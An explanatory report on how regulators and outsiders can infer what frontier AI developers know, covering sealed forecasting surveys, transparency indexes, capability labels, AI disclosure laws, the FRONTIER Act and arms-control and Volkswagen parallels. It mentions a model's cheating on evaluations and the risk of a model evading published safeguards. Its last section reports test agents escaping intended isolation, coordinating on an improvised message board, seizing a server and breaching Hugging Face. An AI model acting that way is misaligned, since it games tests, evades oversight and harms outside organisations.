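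Lobbying makes it harder to infer what lawmakers believe from the bills they support. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against superintelligence drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group. The wording is good evidence of what ControlAI believes but weaker evidence of what MPs believe, because they may support a bill either because it convinced them or because they want a debate, and such bills rarely become law. A change in an official's conduct right after a test result is more informative, because the official's view of the harm and cost has probably stayed the same.

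### How to measure the gap directly

Asking developers, evaluators and officials to predict the same test result before it is published would provide better evidence. Suppose an evaluator is about to run a new model ten times against a simulated network with active defenders. The organisers would first fix the model version, harness, token budget and scoring rule. Each participant would then answer four questions in private, and a third party would keep the answers sealed until the result is published.

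| Question | What a difference between groups could show |
|---|---|
| How many of the ten attempts will succeed? | Different evidence or expectations about the model |
| How likely is it that the model can take over a well-defended real network? | The overall disagreement |
| How likely would that be after 0 to 2 successes, and after 3 or more? | Different views of what the test means |
| What will the other groups answer on average? | Mistakes about each other's beliefs |

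Forecasts about AI capabilities need a fixed scoring rule. In an informal poll posted on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, METR staff gave an average chance of 68 percent that the 50 percent time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29 percent that it would pass 32 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is below both thresholds or above both, depending on how METR scores the model's cheating.

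The third question follows a pilot in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted the effects of AI given several hypothetical evaluation results. The question also lets the organisers check whether a person's answers are consistent. Suppose an official sees a 40 percent chance of three or more successes, and thinks a real takeover would be 75 percent likely after such a result and 10 percent likely otherwise. The official's overall estimate should be 0.4 × 75 + 0.6 × 10 = 36 percent. If the official wrote 60, the organisers should ask why. In the survey of security practitioners, 19 of 111 people gave inconsistent forecasts, with their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in the wrong order.

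After the test, the organisers would share all the evidence and repeat the questions. Any part of the gap that closes probably came from unequal information. The rest would come from different priors or different views of the test, and the third question helps to distinguish between these two causes.

Participants also need a reason to answer honestly. A common method penalises each person by the square of their error, (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent and 0.30 for reporting 40 percent. But no prize would outweigh a developer's commercial interests, so confidentiality matters more. Developers' staff should answer before they see their own company's results, so that their answers are predictions.

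A developer's sealed answers could later be compared with its public claims. If both were equally wrong, the developer was probably mistaken, but if only the public claims were wrong, it may have been misleading people. A developer expecting this comparison might refuse to take part, or might coordinate its employees' answers. To prevent this, the organisers would probably have to promise to publish only averages across several developers, but then no single developer's answers could be compared with its claims.

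If answers within each group have a typical spread of 25 percentage points, the survey could measure the gap between two groups to within about 13 points with 30 people in each group, or about 22 points with ten. Employees of one company share much of the same information, so repeating the survey for several models would add more than asking more employees about one model.

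## Published reports and legal duties

Until someone runs such a survey, outsiders must infer what a developer believes from the documents it publishes or files. A system card is a developer's report published with a new model, covering the model's test results, safeguards and known problems. A safety framework is a company policy that sets capability thresholds and the safeguards for each. A statutory report is required by law and often goes to a regulator in confidence.

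| Document | Usual contents | Main readers | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests of capabilities and risks, safeguards, known problems | Customers, researchers, journalists, rivals | Which tests the developer left out, and how much elicitation went into the rest |
| Safety framework | Thresholds, planned safeguards, who decides on a release | The same people, and regulators | Whether staff follow it when a release is urgent |
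| Statutory report | Incidents, summaries of risk assessments, sometimes audit results | Mainly the regulator | Nearly everything, if the report is confidential |

Anyone with access to the model can repeat a published test if the developer also releases the prompts and software it used. But if the developer says it looked for other dangers and found none, outsiders cannot repeat that search. A regulator with a confidential summary knows more than the public, but it still has to trust the developer unless it can test the model or read the developer's records.

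### What companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 AI companies disclose about their main models. It scored each company on 100 items: 34 about data, computing power and other inputs, 30 about the model itself, and 36 about its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote reports for the index, and the researchers themselves gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

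The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four others formed a middle group that averaged 36.

The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But they changed the items and added companies between the two years, so the true size of the fall is uncertain. Harder items might explain why Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 points, but probably not why Meta lost 29 and Mistral 37. Information that companies stopped disclosing is better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

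Companies disclosed least about their training data and compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many test results, but often didn't explain their methods or give enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with its test questions. Such overlap can make a model seem more capable than it is. If a model has seen 30 of 100 test questions in training and answers all of those correctly, but only half of the other 70, its published score is 65 percent even though it scores only 50 percent on unfamiliar questions.

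The index measures how much a company discloses, so a company could score well with inaccurate reports. The index also partly measures effort, since companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Voluntary promises are also hard to score, because outsiders can check only some of them. They can see whether a company named its outside testers, as it promised, but not whether it protected its model from theft as well as it promised.

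The theory of unraveling predicts that companies with good news will disclose it to stand out. However, the five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, customers and regulators are not treating missing information as bad news, much like the trusting receivers in the laboratory.

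Independent checks seem to be rare in safety research too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten papers. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. One person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28 percent.

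### Models that companies use themselves

A system card normally comes out with a model's release, so it can miss months of use inside the company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to report about that period. It focuses on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models. A faulty or compromised model could manipulate safety research or poison its successor's training data. Its definition includes models that the company also sells, because they can do the same damage if they have access to the training systems.

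They list questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and give priority to four:

- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models in relevant areas?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?

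Answering the question about abilities would do the most to help a regulator that has seen only the public model learn what the developer knows. Companies can answer it without revealing much sensitive information. For example, Anthropic disclosed a large jump in Mythos's cyber capabilities before any release.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. The fixed deadline helps guard against honest error, since a developer that has not noticed its model improving would not know to report it. Charnock and colleagues also want a report's length to depend on how much has changed, so that a company whose risks are stable can mostly reaffirm its last one.

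They admit that outsiders would find these reports hard to verify, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic. In the inspection game, a record deters concealment only if someone is likely to discover the truth, and outsiders are least likely to discover it about a model they have never used. The record would still help investigators establish, after an incident, what the company claimed to believe and when.

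### What a precautionary label reveals

OpenAI's safety framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI began treating a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity without proof that it had reached that level. In August, it said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it classified the model as Critical. Each of these statements supports a different inference about what the model can do.

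A company has good reason to take precautions long before it has proof of danger. The probability at which precautions become worthwhile depends on how much harm the company expects, as it does for an official voting on a rule. If stricter safeguards cost 1 unit, they are worthwhile above a 5 percent chance of danger for a company that puts the harm at 20 units, and above 1 percent for one that puts it at 100. When a developer says "We are treating this model as High", a regulator can therefore infer that the developer's estimate is above some cut-off, but the cut-off could be quite low and could differ between companies.

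"Cannot rule out" also depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a regulator gives a model a 20 percent chance of being above the Critical threshold, and the developer's tests never clear a model that is above it. If the tests clear 80 percent of models below the threshold, the phrase raises the regulator's estimate to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 56 percent.

If the tests clear only 20 percent of those models, the developer will nearly always have to use the phrase, and the estimate rises only to 24 percent. So the phrase can indicate a serious concern about the model or just that the tests are poor.

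| Wording | What the regulator learns | What remains open | What to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We treat it as High" | The developer thinks the risk justifies the safeguards | Whether the model has reached the level | How likely do you think it is? |
| "We cannot rule out Critical" | The tests did not settle the matter | Whether the model is strong or the tests are weak | How often would these tests clear a safe model? |
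| "It is Critical" | The developer accepts that the model meets its definition | How far above the threshold it is | What evidence changed your mind? |
| "It has not reached the next threshold" | The developer did not find enough evidence of a crossing | Whether the testers brought out its full ability | Were the scores still rising when you stopped? |

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to Critical in less than a month. It may have obtained new results or decided that the existing ones were enough. A regulator should ask which happened. New results would change the regulator's own estimate of Astra, while a lower standard of proof would mainly change how the regulator reads OpenAI's future statements.

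Anthropic used two of these forms together in June 2026. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next, which concerns novel weapons. Together, the findings put a lower and an upper bound on the model's capability, which is more informative than either finding alone. But the second finding, like any result based on a model failing a test, depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

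A company that admits its model has a dangerous capability usually takes on burdens as a result, which makes the admission more believable. However, cyber skill also attracts customers, so a company might overstate it. A regulator can be more confident in the claim if the company also accepts expensive restrictions, such as withholding the most capable version from most customers.

Precautionary labels may make the public safer, but they can also leave regulators with less information. Once a company has decided to apply the safeguards anyway, it has less reason to pay for tests that would show whether the model needs them. If it then labels every new model High, the label no longer distinguishes a model just below the threshold from one far above it. Regulators would need that information when deciding about a competitor's model or the next threshold. They could recover much of it by asking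 the company for a probability and the test results behind it.

### Duties with penalties

Unlike the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary, several laws now require developers to disclose information or soon will.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Charnock and colleagues note that developers who follow the code are asked to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop other models, but that neither the code nor California's law specifies what to disclose about internal use.

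California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers risks from internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every quarter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

| Law | In force | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
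|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

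SB 53 does not directly require outside evaluation. Two California laws of 2026 cover the outside evaluators. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 covers AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of developers starting in 2028.

The difference between the fines is large enough to affect behaviour. Suppose that hiding a bad result is worth $10 million to a company because it avoids a delay. By the rule given earlier, SB 53's $1 million fine alone deters concealment only if the chance of detection is at least 10/(10 + 1), or 91 percent. A company with €5 billion in yearly turnover faces a maximum EU fine of €150 million, so a 6 percent chance of detection would be enough (treating euros and dollars as equal). Loss of reputation would lower both figures.

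SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely trusted a weak test might escape a penalty if its trust was reasonable. To prove a violation, the state may have to establish what the company knew, which would be hard to do from published documents. The exemption is fair to honest companies, but it also gives companies some reason not to investigate reassuring results too closely.

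### The proposed federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, and each tier also carries the duties below it:

- **All frontier developers** would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce.
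- **Large developers**, with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and over $50 million in revenue within three years, would publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
- **Very large developers**, with at least $10 billion in such spending and over $5 billion in revenue, would retain a licensed independent verification organisation, with access to unredacted records at any time.

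Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day, so one that lasts 30 days could cost $30 million. With a penalty that large, a 25 percent chance of detection would deter concealment in the previous example. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating a suspension order would cost up to $10 million a day.

Because the tiers depend on computing power and money, a developer cannot escape them by reporting a less capable model. This avoids a problem that disclosure theory identifies with capability thresholds, which give developers that expect to fall below them no reason to come forward. But computing power and money are crude measures of danger. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but provides no matching power to lower them. If better training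 methods made it possible to build a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would probably have to change the law.

A large developer would choose its yearly auditor and could pay it, although neither could have a financial interest in the other. This resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Verification organisations would face more pressure to be accurate, because the government would have to revoke their licences if models they had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. A verifier could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. This exception would reward finding faults, but it might also lead verifiers to list every conceivable fault to protect themselves.

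Under the bill, verifiers would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If both sides value the benefits at $10 billion and the harm from a catastrophe at $200 billion, the model passes when the chance of a catastrophe is below 5 percent. A verifier that estimates 3 percent would approve it and one that estimates 8 percent would not, even if they agree on every test result. The bill would therefore establish whose judgement counts but would not resolve the disagreement.

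The bill had not passed by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Instead, Trahan began reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without him. The new version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so a version closer to hers may have a better chance in the new Congress.

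The main change concerns state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the official summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, though she had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which laws are stricter, which could be unclear if, for example, a state set a shorter deadline but defined incidents more narrowly.

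*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator who criticised the bill for overriding state laws for three years. The three-year limit comes from an earlier, broader draft of June 2026, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The official summary of the July bill mentions no time limit.

### The case against wider disclosure

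Published details of a company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a model acting against its developer's intentions, evade them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually publish how they train a model to behave well, but should describe the systems that catch violations only in outline, giving the full account to regulators and trusted evaluators. This answers most of the security objection to publishing, but the public would have to rely on people who cannot explain all their reasons.

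Visible redactions can limit that loss. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact trade secrets and security details but require them to justify the redactions. A reader who sees a redacted test result at least knows that the test took place. If the report left the result out without saying so, the reader couldn't tell whether the developer was withholding evidence or had none.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The share of computing power that a developer gives to its internal models could reveal its research strategy, and a sudden increase might push rivals to speed up their own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries that hide the exact figures, or giving the figures to regulators and trusted third parties in confidence. They would also let a developer wait briefly before telling the public which model family an internal model belongs to, as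 long as it tells auditors and regulators first. The delay would do the public little harm in most cases, but it would be dangerous if the regulator had to wait too.

Developers subject to several laws have to produce several reports. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued at the debate Keith covered that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. His objection is weaker against laws that apply only to developers of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues expect each additional report to cost fairly little once a company has a system for producing them, but they did not estimate the costs.

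A harder objection is that companies may meet the legal requirements while disclosing little about the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues, in comments on a proposed federal framework, that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber and biological capabilities. It points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. Companies might then report whatever is easiest to measure, or do no more than the law requires.

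Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, replies that the law should not prescribe a test. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could remove those whose work fails. This would keep outdated tests out of the statute, but officials would still have to judge whether each verifier's methods are adequate before granting a licence, with the same lack of agreed measures. The July bill gives them only 180 days to write the licensing rules. A verifier's failure might also become visible only after serious harm.

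Disclosure duties can reduce what a company knows about itself, as in the earlier example of a duty to report without a duty to test. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices. Confidential reviews would make finding a problem less embarrassing, but a regulator could still act on it. An audited duty to test would therefore probably help more than a longer list of things to report.

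## Past cases from arms control, war and vehicle testing

Frontier AI laws are too recent to show how well they work when a developer has something to hide or has misjudged its own model. In some older disputes, archives, inspections and court cases later established much of what each side knew, so one can compare beliefs with facts.

### Iraq: denying weapons it no longer had

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had to declare everything and bore the burden of proof, inspectors checked the declarations, and the Council then decided whether to lift sanctions.

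Iraq at first handed over only its most obvious missiles and chemical weapons, according to Duelfer (2010), who helped run the UN inspections and later led the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. According to the group, Iraq also refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. It hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

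By then Iraq had few weapons left to hide. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the group's 2004 report, concludes that Iraq's capability was "essentially destroyed in 1991". Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons secretly, without inspectors present, and later could not prove it had done so. US forces eventually recovered several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s, but no militarily significant stocks.

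Western governments believed that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that US intelligence reached this conclusion in 1997, 1999 and 2002 almost entirely by presumption. Because Iraq was skilled at concealment, analysts did not expect to find direct evidence. Suppose an analyst thought there was an 80 percent chance that Iraq had an active programme, and a 90 percent chance that such a programme would stay hidden. Finding nothing would lower the first estimate only to 78 percent. If the analyst instead thought the programme had a 20 percent chance of staying hidden, finding nothing would lower the estimate to 44 percent.

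In December 2002, Iraq declared that it had no weapons of mass destruction, and the US and British governments dismissed the declaration. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) later called it the most accurate account of Iraq's programmes yet assembled. But Iraq had made false declarations before, and outsiders had no easy way to tell that this one was different. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that the inspections had largely disarmed Iraq, but nobody outside the country was convinced.

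Even many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons, RFE/RL reported from Duelfer's testimony to the US Senate. Fearful scientists sent up glowing progress reports, and Middle East Forum's *About Those Iraqi WMD* quotes a finding that some doubt remained "even for Saddam". According to The Foreign Service Journal, Saddam thought the United States must know the true state of his programmes. If so, he may have seen American demands as a pretext when they partly reflected real doubt.

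### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

Duelfer testified that Saddam deliberately kept his capabilities ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation, citing later archival research that found no evidence for it and ample evidence against it. They argue that Iraq was protecting Saddam from a coup. The United States was secretly supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office responsible for concealing weapons was also in charge of his personal security, so inspecting the concealment effort would have exposed his security arrangements. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

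Nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites or his palaces. This pattern supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation, since a leader who only wanted to create doubt could have blocked inspectors anywhere. But well-guarded sites are also good places to hide weapons, so the American suspicion was reasonable at the time.

*Regime Strategic Intent* gives a further motive. Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the expertise to rebuild his weapons later, and he wanted those weapons mainly because of Iran. This is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's account, because Iran could explain why he wanted future weapons without explaining why he kept inspectors out of his palaces.

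The search settled what weapons Iraq possessed, but the evidence about what Saddam planned to do next is weaker. The investigators found no written plan to revive the weapons programs, and many of their witnesses were prisoners who feared prosecution. PBS (2004) adds that the regime avoided keeping written records. The Arms Control Association reported that President Bush nevertheless said the report proved Saddam's intent to produce such weapons, while the article in the Taipei Times dismissed the evidence of intent as hearsay and conjecture.

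### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

A weak country can benefit from doubt about its weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that may try to arm and a big power that may attack it. The big power can be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove never attacks, a hawk attacks even an armed opponent, and an opportunist attacks only if it thinks the small power is probably unarmed. Inspectors could establish with certainty whether the small power has weapons, but it can refuse to let the inspectors in.

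With full disclosure, an unarmed small power invites an attack by opportunists, so it always tries to arm. Without inspections, some opportunists hold back because it might be armed. Let *k* be the cost of a weapons programme, *σ* the chance that it succeeds and *γ* the value of the weapons to the small power if it is attacked. Secret weapons cannot change the chance of an attack, so an ordinary small power arms only if

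chance of attack > *k* / (*σγ*).

If *k* is 1, *σ* is 0.5 and *γ* is 5, the smaller power arms only when it sees more than a 40 percent chance of attack. Doubt can keep its estimate of that chance low enough to make arming less attractive. For some costs, every type of big power is then better off without inspections, including the opportunists who would have used the information from them.

Unraveling fails in this model because an armed country also has a reason to stay silent. There is a small chance that it is reckless enough to share its weapons with terrorists, and revealing the weapons could convince the big power that it is that reckless.

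The model fits Iraq's relations with Iran better than its relations with the United States. Iran might have exploited proof that Iraq was weak, whereas the United States invaded largely because it believed Iraq was armed. Baliga and Sjöström briefly consider a "tough dove", which attacks only an armed country, but leave it out of the main model. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country that faces one adversary of each kind, a military version of the two-audience problem. Whether the country stays ambiguous depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

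### When an inspection reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman generalize their explanation of Iraq into a theory of why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to deter cheating, but they may also reveal where the inspected country is vulnerable. If they reveal too much, the inspecting side may exploit what it has learned instead of keeping the agreement.

The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. In their model, a state keeps a deal without inspections if

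*δ* [*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] *S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in one period, *τ* the chance that monitoring detects an attempt, *S* the total value the deal creates, *G* the gain from new weapons compared with being punished, *k* the cost of arming and *δ* the weight given to the next period. The left side is what the state risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

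With invented values of 0.95 for *δ*, 4 for *S*, 12 for *G* and 0.3 for *k*, monitoring must detect at least 13 percent of attempts if secret arming succeeds 10 percent of the time, and at least 40 percent if it succeeds 20 percent of the time. When spies and satellites cannot reach this minimum, the state has to admit inspectors, but it can safely let them see only up to a certain maximum. No deal is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

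Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods:

- **Between the world wars,** the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and were hard to hide. They failed to limit armies and air forces. Britain feared that inspectors would expose its depleted stocks, and with them the weakness of its promise to defend France.
- **During the Cold War,** satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but not mobile ones. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not safely accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead used narrower inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of the others.
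- **In Iraq,** the inspections that would have satisfied the United States would also have helped it to overthrow Saddam, so no acceptable level existed.

The missile talks are the most persuasive case because a change in the method of inspection preceded the agreement, although the Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about how much its secrets mattered. Coe and Vaynman answer the objection that inspectors could never prove Iraq had no weapons by arguing that the Iraq Survey Group later satisfied the United States at modest cost. But the group worked under a military occupation, with the former leaders in prison, so its success is weak evidence about inspections that a sitting government must accept.

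### The Falklands: two failed forecasts

On 2 April 1982, Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claimed. Britain sent a fleet, and the Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June. Hipel, Wang and Fraser published a hypergame analysis of the conflict in 1988. This method models a separate game for each party, which suits the war because neither government had expected what happened. The table gives a simplified reconstruction from the historical record, not their full model.

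| | Argentina's game | Britain's game |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina's main choice | Wait or seize the islands | Keep negotiating or gradually increase the pressure |
| Britain's expected response | Protest, then negotiate | Keep talking |
| Predicted outcome | Argentina holds the islands during talks | No invasion for now |

Argentina chose to invade in the game as it saw it, and Britain, which had not expected an invasion so soon, chose to fight. The result was a war that neither side's game had predicted. According to Freedman, few people abroad appreciated the Falkland Islands' symbolic importance to Argentina. President Galtieri had privately promised to take them by January 1983, and his government was planning the occupation before the last round of talks in February 1982.

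Hindsight is a problem here, as with any hypergame built after the event. Argentina could wait, or it could invade and Britain could either accept the invasion or fight. Argentina can rank these three outcomes in six ways and can expect Britain either to accept or to fight, which gives 12 possible models of its thinking. Six of them predict an invasion, and in three of those Argentina correctly expects a war and prefers it to waiting. The invasion alone is therefore not evidence of misperception. *Game tree analysis of international crises* illustrates the problem by claiming that its models can explain such outcomes whether or not the parties have perfect information.

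Evidence from before the invasion can narrow the choice of models. Argentina had received only five of the 14 Super Étendard strike aircraft it had ordered from France. A government that expected to fight the Royal Navy would probably have waited for the rest, so the models in which Argentina wanted a war are less plausible. *Conflict Resolution and the Falkland Islands Invasions* reduces hindsight by using judgements that a group of international business people made before the British fleet arrived. Later events could prove such an analysis wrong, which makes it a better test, although business people may reason differently from generals.

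Given this kind of evidence, the hypergame explains reasonably well how two governments could each make a sensible choice and end up in a war neither had expected.

### Volkswagen: sixteen months of explanations

In May 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars. They were not looking for cheating. Both Volkswagens passed the official laboratory test, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on similar drives, so ordinary road conditions probably did not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

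The notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent to Volkswagen in September 2015, and the company's guilty plea in 2017, describe what followed:

1. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions.
2. In December 2014, it recalled about half a million cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem.
3. California's regulator tested updated cars and found only a limited improvement. It widened its tests, and none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results.
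4. The regulators made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation.
5. In August 2015, an employee defied instructions and told the California regulator that the cars behaved differently under test. Volkswagen formally admitted it on 3 September.

Each explanation was plausible at first, and an honest company with a faulty design might have offered it. The regulator could tell deception from error because it could test each explanation by measurement. If the update had worked, emissions on the road would have fallen to near the limit.

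The regulators also did not need to prove bad faith before acting. They withheld approval of Volkswagen's new models until it could explain the old ones, which made further delay expensive for the company. The guilty plea later established that employees had knowingly deceived the regulators and destroyed documents. Without it, outsiders would know much less about who had lied and who had merely repeated what colleagues told them.

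### What carries over to frontier AI

A regulator can apply the lessons of the Volkswagen case by comparing a model's results in official tests with its behavior in ordinary use, and by asking the developer what evidence to expect if each explanation of a discrepancy is correct. Outsiders could buy the cars and test them. They can also test a public AI model, but not one that a company uses only internally. AI regulators also mostly lack the car regulators' strongest means of pressure, the power to withhold approval, because the EU and US state laws described earlier do not require approval before each release.

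A car's emissions are also far better defined than a model's capabilities. Nitrogen oxide emissions have a unit and a legal limit, and instruments can measure them on the road. An AI model's score varies with the test set-up, so a gap between two test results is much weaker evidence of cheating. Volkswagen also knew why its cars passed, so persistent questioning could produce an admission. The same questioning may not work on an AI developer, because the developer may not know what its model can do.

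Iraq is the closer parallel for that kind of ignorance. Like Saddam's scientists, a developer's staff may report what executives want to hear, and the executives may then sincerely pass on false information. A regulator that interviews only the executives would miss the error. Iraq's early deception also made its later honesty hard to believe. Similarly, a developer caught issuing one misleading report may need outside proof even for a true one, so it should keep records that an auditor can check.

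The trade-off between transparency and security probably applies to AI as well. By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, it should be severe when the thing to be checked is small, easy to disguise as civilian, or kept near other secrets. An AI model meets all three criteria because it is a set of files, the same model can write business software or attack a network, and the computers that run it may also hold trade secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

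The risk of an inspection depends on who conducts it. A domestic regulator has little reason to attack the company it inspects, so the developer mainly has to fear leaks to competitors or thieves, and confidentiality rules may be enough. An inspection by a rival government could reveal how to steal a model or how far behind a country is, which is closer to the problem in Iraq.

An evaluator could reduce the risk by running agreed tests and reporting only the results, as the missile sensor suggests. But while negotiators can agree in advance on a missile's size and weight, nobody has a similar list of signs for every dangerous capability, so an evaluator restricted to fixed tests could miss a capability that nobody had thought to test for. A third party could look more widely if both sides trusted it to keep their secrets. Iraq's experience with the CIA is a reason to settle, before inspectors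 arrive, who employs them and who else receives their findings.

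## Incident reports of 2026: who knew what, and when

Volkswagen's guilty plea eventually established much of what the company had known, but there is no such record yet for the AI incidents of 2026. Several times that year, AI models under test gained access to other organisations' computer systems, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from the developers. One party often knew about a breach days or weeks before another. The party that knew first may have been hiding the breach, misunderstood what it saw, or thought it had no duty to report it yet.

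### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using software tools.) OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. But according to its technical report of 26 August, some of its staff had noticed parts of the problem nearly eight weeks earlier.

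| Date | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and internet access that the rules did not allow | One internal team knew, but the leaders of incident response apparently did not |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network and using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of a server that supplies software packages | Responders took the server offline, and tests resumed on 7 July after repairs |
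| 19 July | Unusual activity involving internal accounts | Responders stopped the tests and investigated |

OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), says more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

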